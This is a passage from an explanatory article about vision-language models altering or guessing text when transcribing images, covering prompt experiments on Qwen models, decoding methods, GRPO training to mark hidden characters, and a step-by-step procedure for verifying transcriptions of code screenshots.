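Preventing models from altering text would save some of this checking. Lee and colleagues added a ban on corrections to the prompt for two small Qwen models, along with a warning that the page might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters. With this prompt, FaithC4's alterations added 30% to 48% fewer errors.

That range overstates the benefit, because the longer prompt also caused more errors on clean pages. The table adds the two kinds of error together to give the total word error rate:

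| Model and prompt | Original pages | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, short prompt | 0.29% | 2.33% | 2.34% | 1.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no corrections | 0.66% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 1.79% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, short prompt | 0.25% | 1.73% | 1.88% | 0.99% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no corrections | 0.34% | 1.38% | 1.44% | 0.84% |

Total errors on the altered pages fell by 10% to 26%. If the added errors grow in proportion to the number of scrambled words, the longer prompt reduces Qwen3-VL-4B's total errors only when more than about 2.8% of the words are scrambled, and Qwen3.5-4B's only above about 1.5%. Most documents contain far fewer mistakes. The longer prompt can still be worthwhile for someone looking for a bug, who would accept a few more random errors to keep the faulty line intact.

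Lee and colleagues also switched on the models' reasoning mode, which changed little. The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would help, because Qwen3-VL-4B wrote no reasoning and Qwen3.5-4B wrote empty blocks. However, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages fell back to 0.29% in this mode. Since the model hadn't reasoned, the set-up rather than the instruction may have caused part of the earlier rise.

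Changing how a model picks its tokens is less dependable than prompting it. *Reading or Guessing?* tested two methods, M3ID and VCD, that favour tokens whose probability depends on the image. M3ID lowered the median character error rate of two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points on Greek but raised it by 7.8 and 2.9 points on Arabic. VCD helped on Arabic and had no significant effect on Greek. Having a language model clean up the text afterwards, without the image, improved the output of four of seven systems on Greek but worsened that of six on Arabic. Cleaning up a transcription of buggy code this way would encourage the model to fix the bug.

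### Training models to leave gaps

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, a NeurIPS paper, trained a model to stop guessing at text it can't see. They took images of receipts, identity cards and similar documents and blurred or covered some of the characters. During training, the model gives several answers to each question, and a program rewards them by three rules:

- The answer must keep every clear character.
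- It must include characters that are partly hidden but that a person could still recognise, and mark them as damaged.
- It must leave a space for characters that nobody could recognise.

For example, if the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly covered and the "ti" is completely hidden, the right answer includes the "e" but leaves a gap for "ti", although any reader could guess the word. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

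$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a digit in a nutrition table was hidden. A Qwen model without this training answered "54.1g", while the trained one wrote the 5, a marker for the hidden digit, and ".1g".

The trained model has 7 billion parameters and scored about 28 points higher than GPT-4o on 400 test questions about damaged documents. GPT-4o is an old model, and it was not trained on similar examples, while the trained model was trained on 2,000 of them. The gap is therefore better evidence that this training helps than that the trained model is the better reader.

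Lee and colleagues point out that filling in hidden text is a different fault from overriding legible text. A model should leave a gap where a pop-up menu covers the end of `range(k - 1)`, but it should copy the line exactly when all of it is visible, even if the code looks wrong. A model could learn to leave gaps perfectly and still write `range(k)` for a clearly visible `range(k - 1)`, because nothing in that image is hidden.

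The rule about clear characters could discourage such repairs only where the clear text is unexpected. Text on an ordinary receipt usually isn't, so a model that overrides odd text would rarely lose reward. Training a model not to make repairs requires images with legible mistakes, like the altered words that Wang, Huang and colleagues used. For code, these would be screenshots of programs with planted bugs.

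### A procedure for code

The following steps put the stronger checks first and leave the decisions to a person.

1. **Use text if it exists.** Paste the code, or let the agent open the file. Many PDFs also contain text that a program can extract. The workflow in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) compares transcriptions with this text wherever it is available, to make sure that nothing is missing. Extracted text can have faults of its own, such as the line-break hyphens that the DAISY Consortium found.
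2. **Ask for a literal copy first.** Make this a separate request, and don't yet say what the program should do or what is wrong with it, since that might suggest a repair. Tell the model to keep mistakes and indentation and to mark anything it can't read.
3. **Make a second copy with an unlike reader.** Traditional OCR is the best choice if the screenshot is sharp enough. A VLM from another developer is the next best, and the same model with an enlarged image comes last.
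4. **List the differences with an ordinary comparison tool.** Keep spaces and line breaks in the comparison. Start with operators, numbers and words that only one copy contains, because look-alike letters will produce most of the false alarms.
5. **Look at each difference in the image.** If a model has to do this, show it only the disputed characters. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, models corrected far fewer typos when the rest of the picture was greyed out.
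6. **Run the checked copy before asking for an analysis.** It should produce the same wrong result or error message that the user saw. Then give the model this text in a new conversation, without the screenshot or the earlier copies.

For `window_sum`, a VLM might return copy B while Tesseract returns the third line with `k - 1` and the fourth with `xs[1]`. The comparison lists both lines. A glance at the image shows that Tesseract's third line and the VLM's fourth line are correct, and the corrected copy returns 11, as the user's program did. The text that the model receives now contains the cause of the wrong sum the user asked about.
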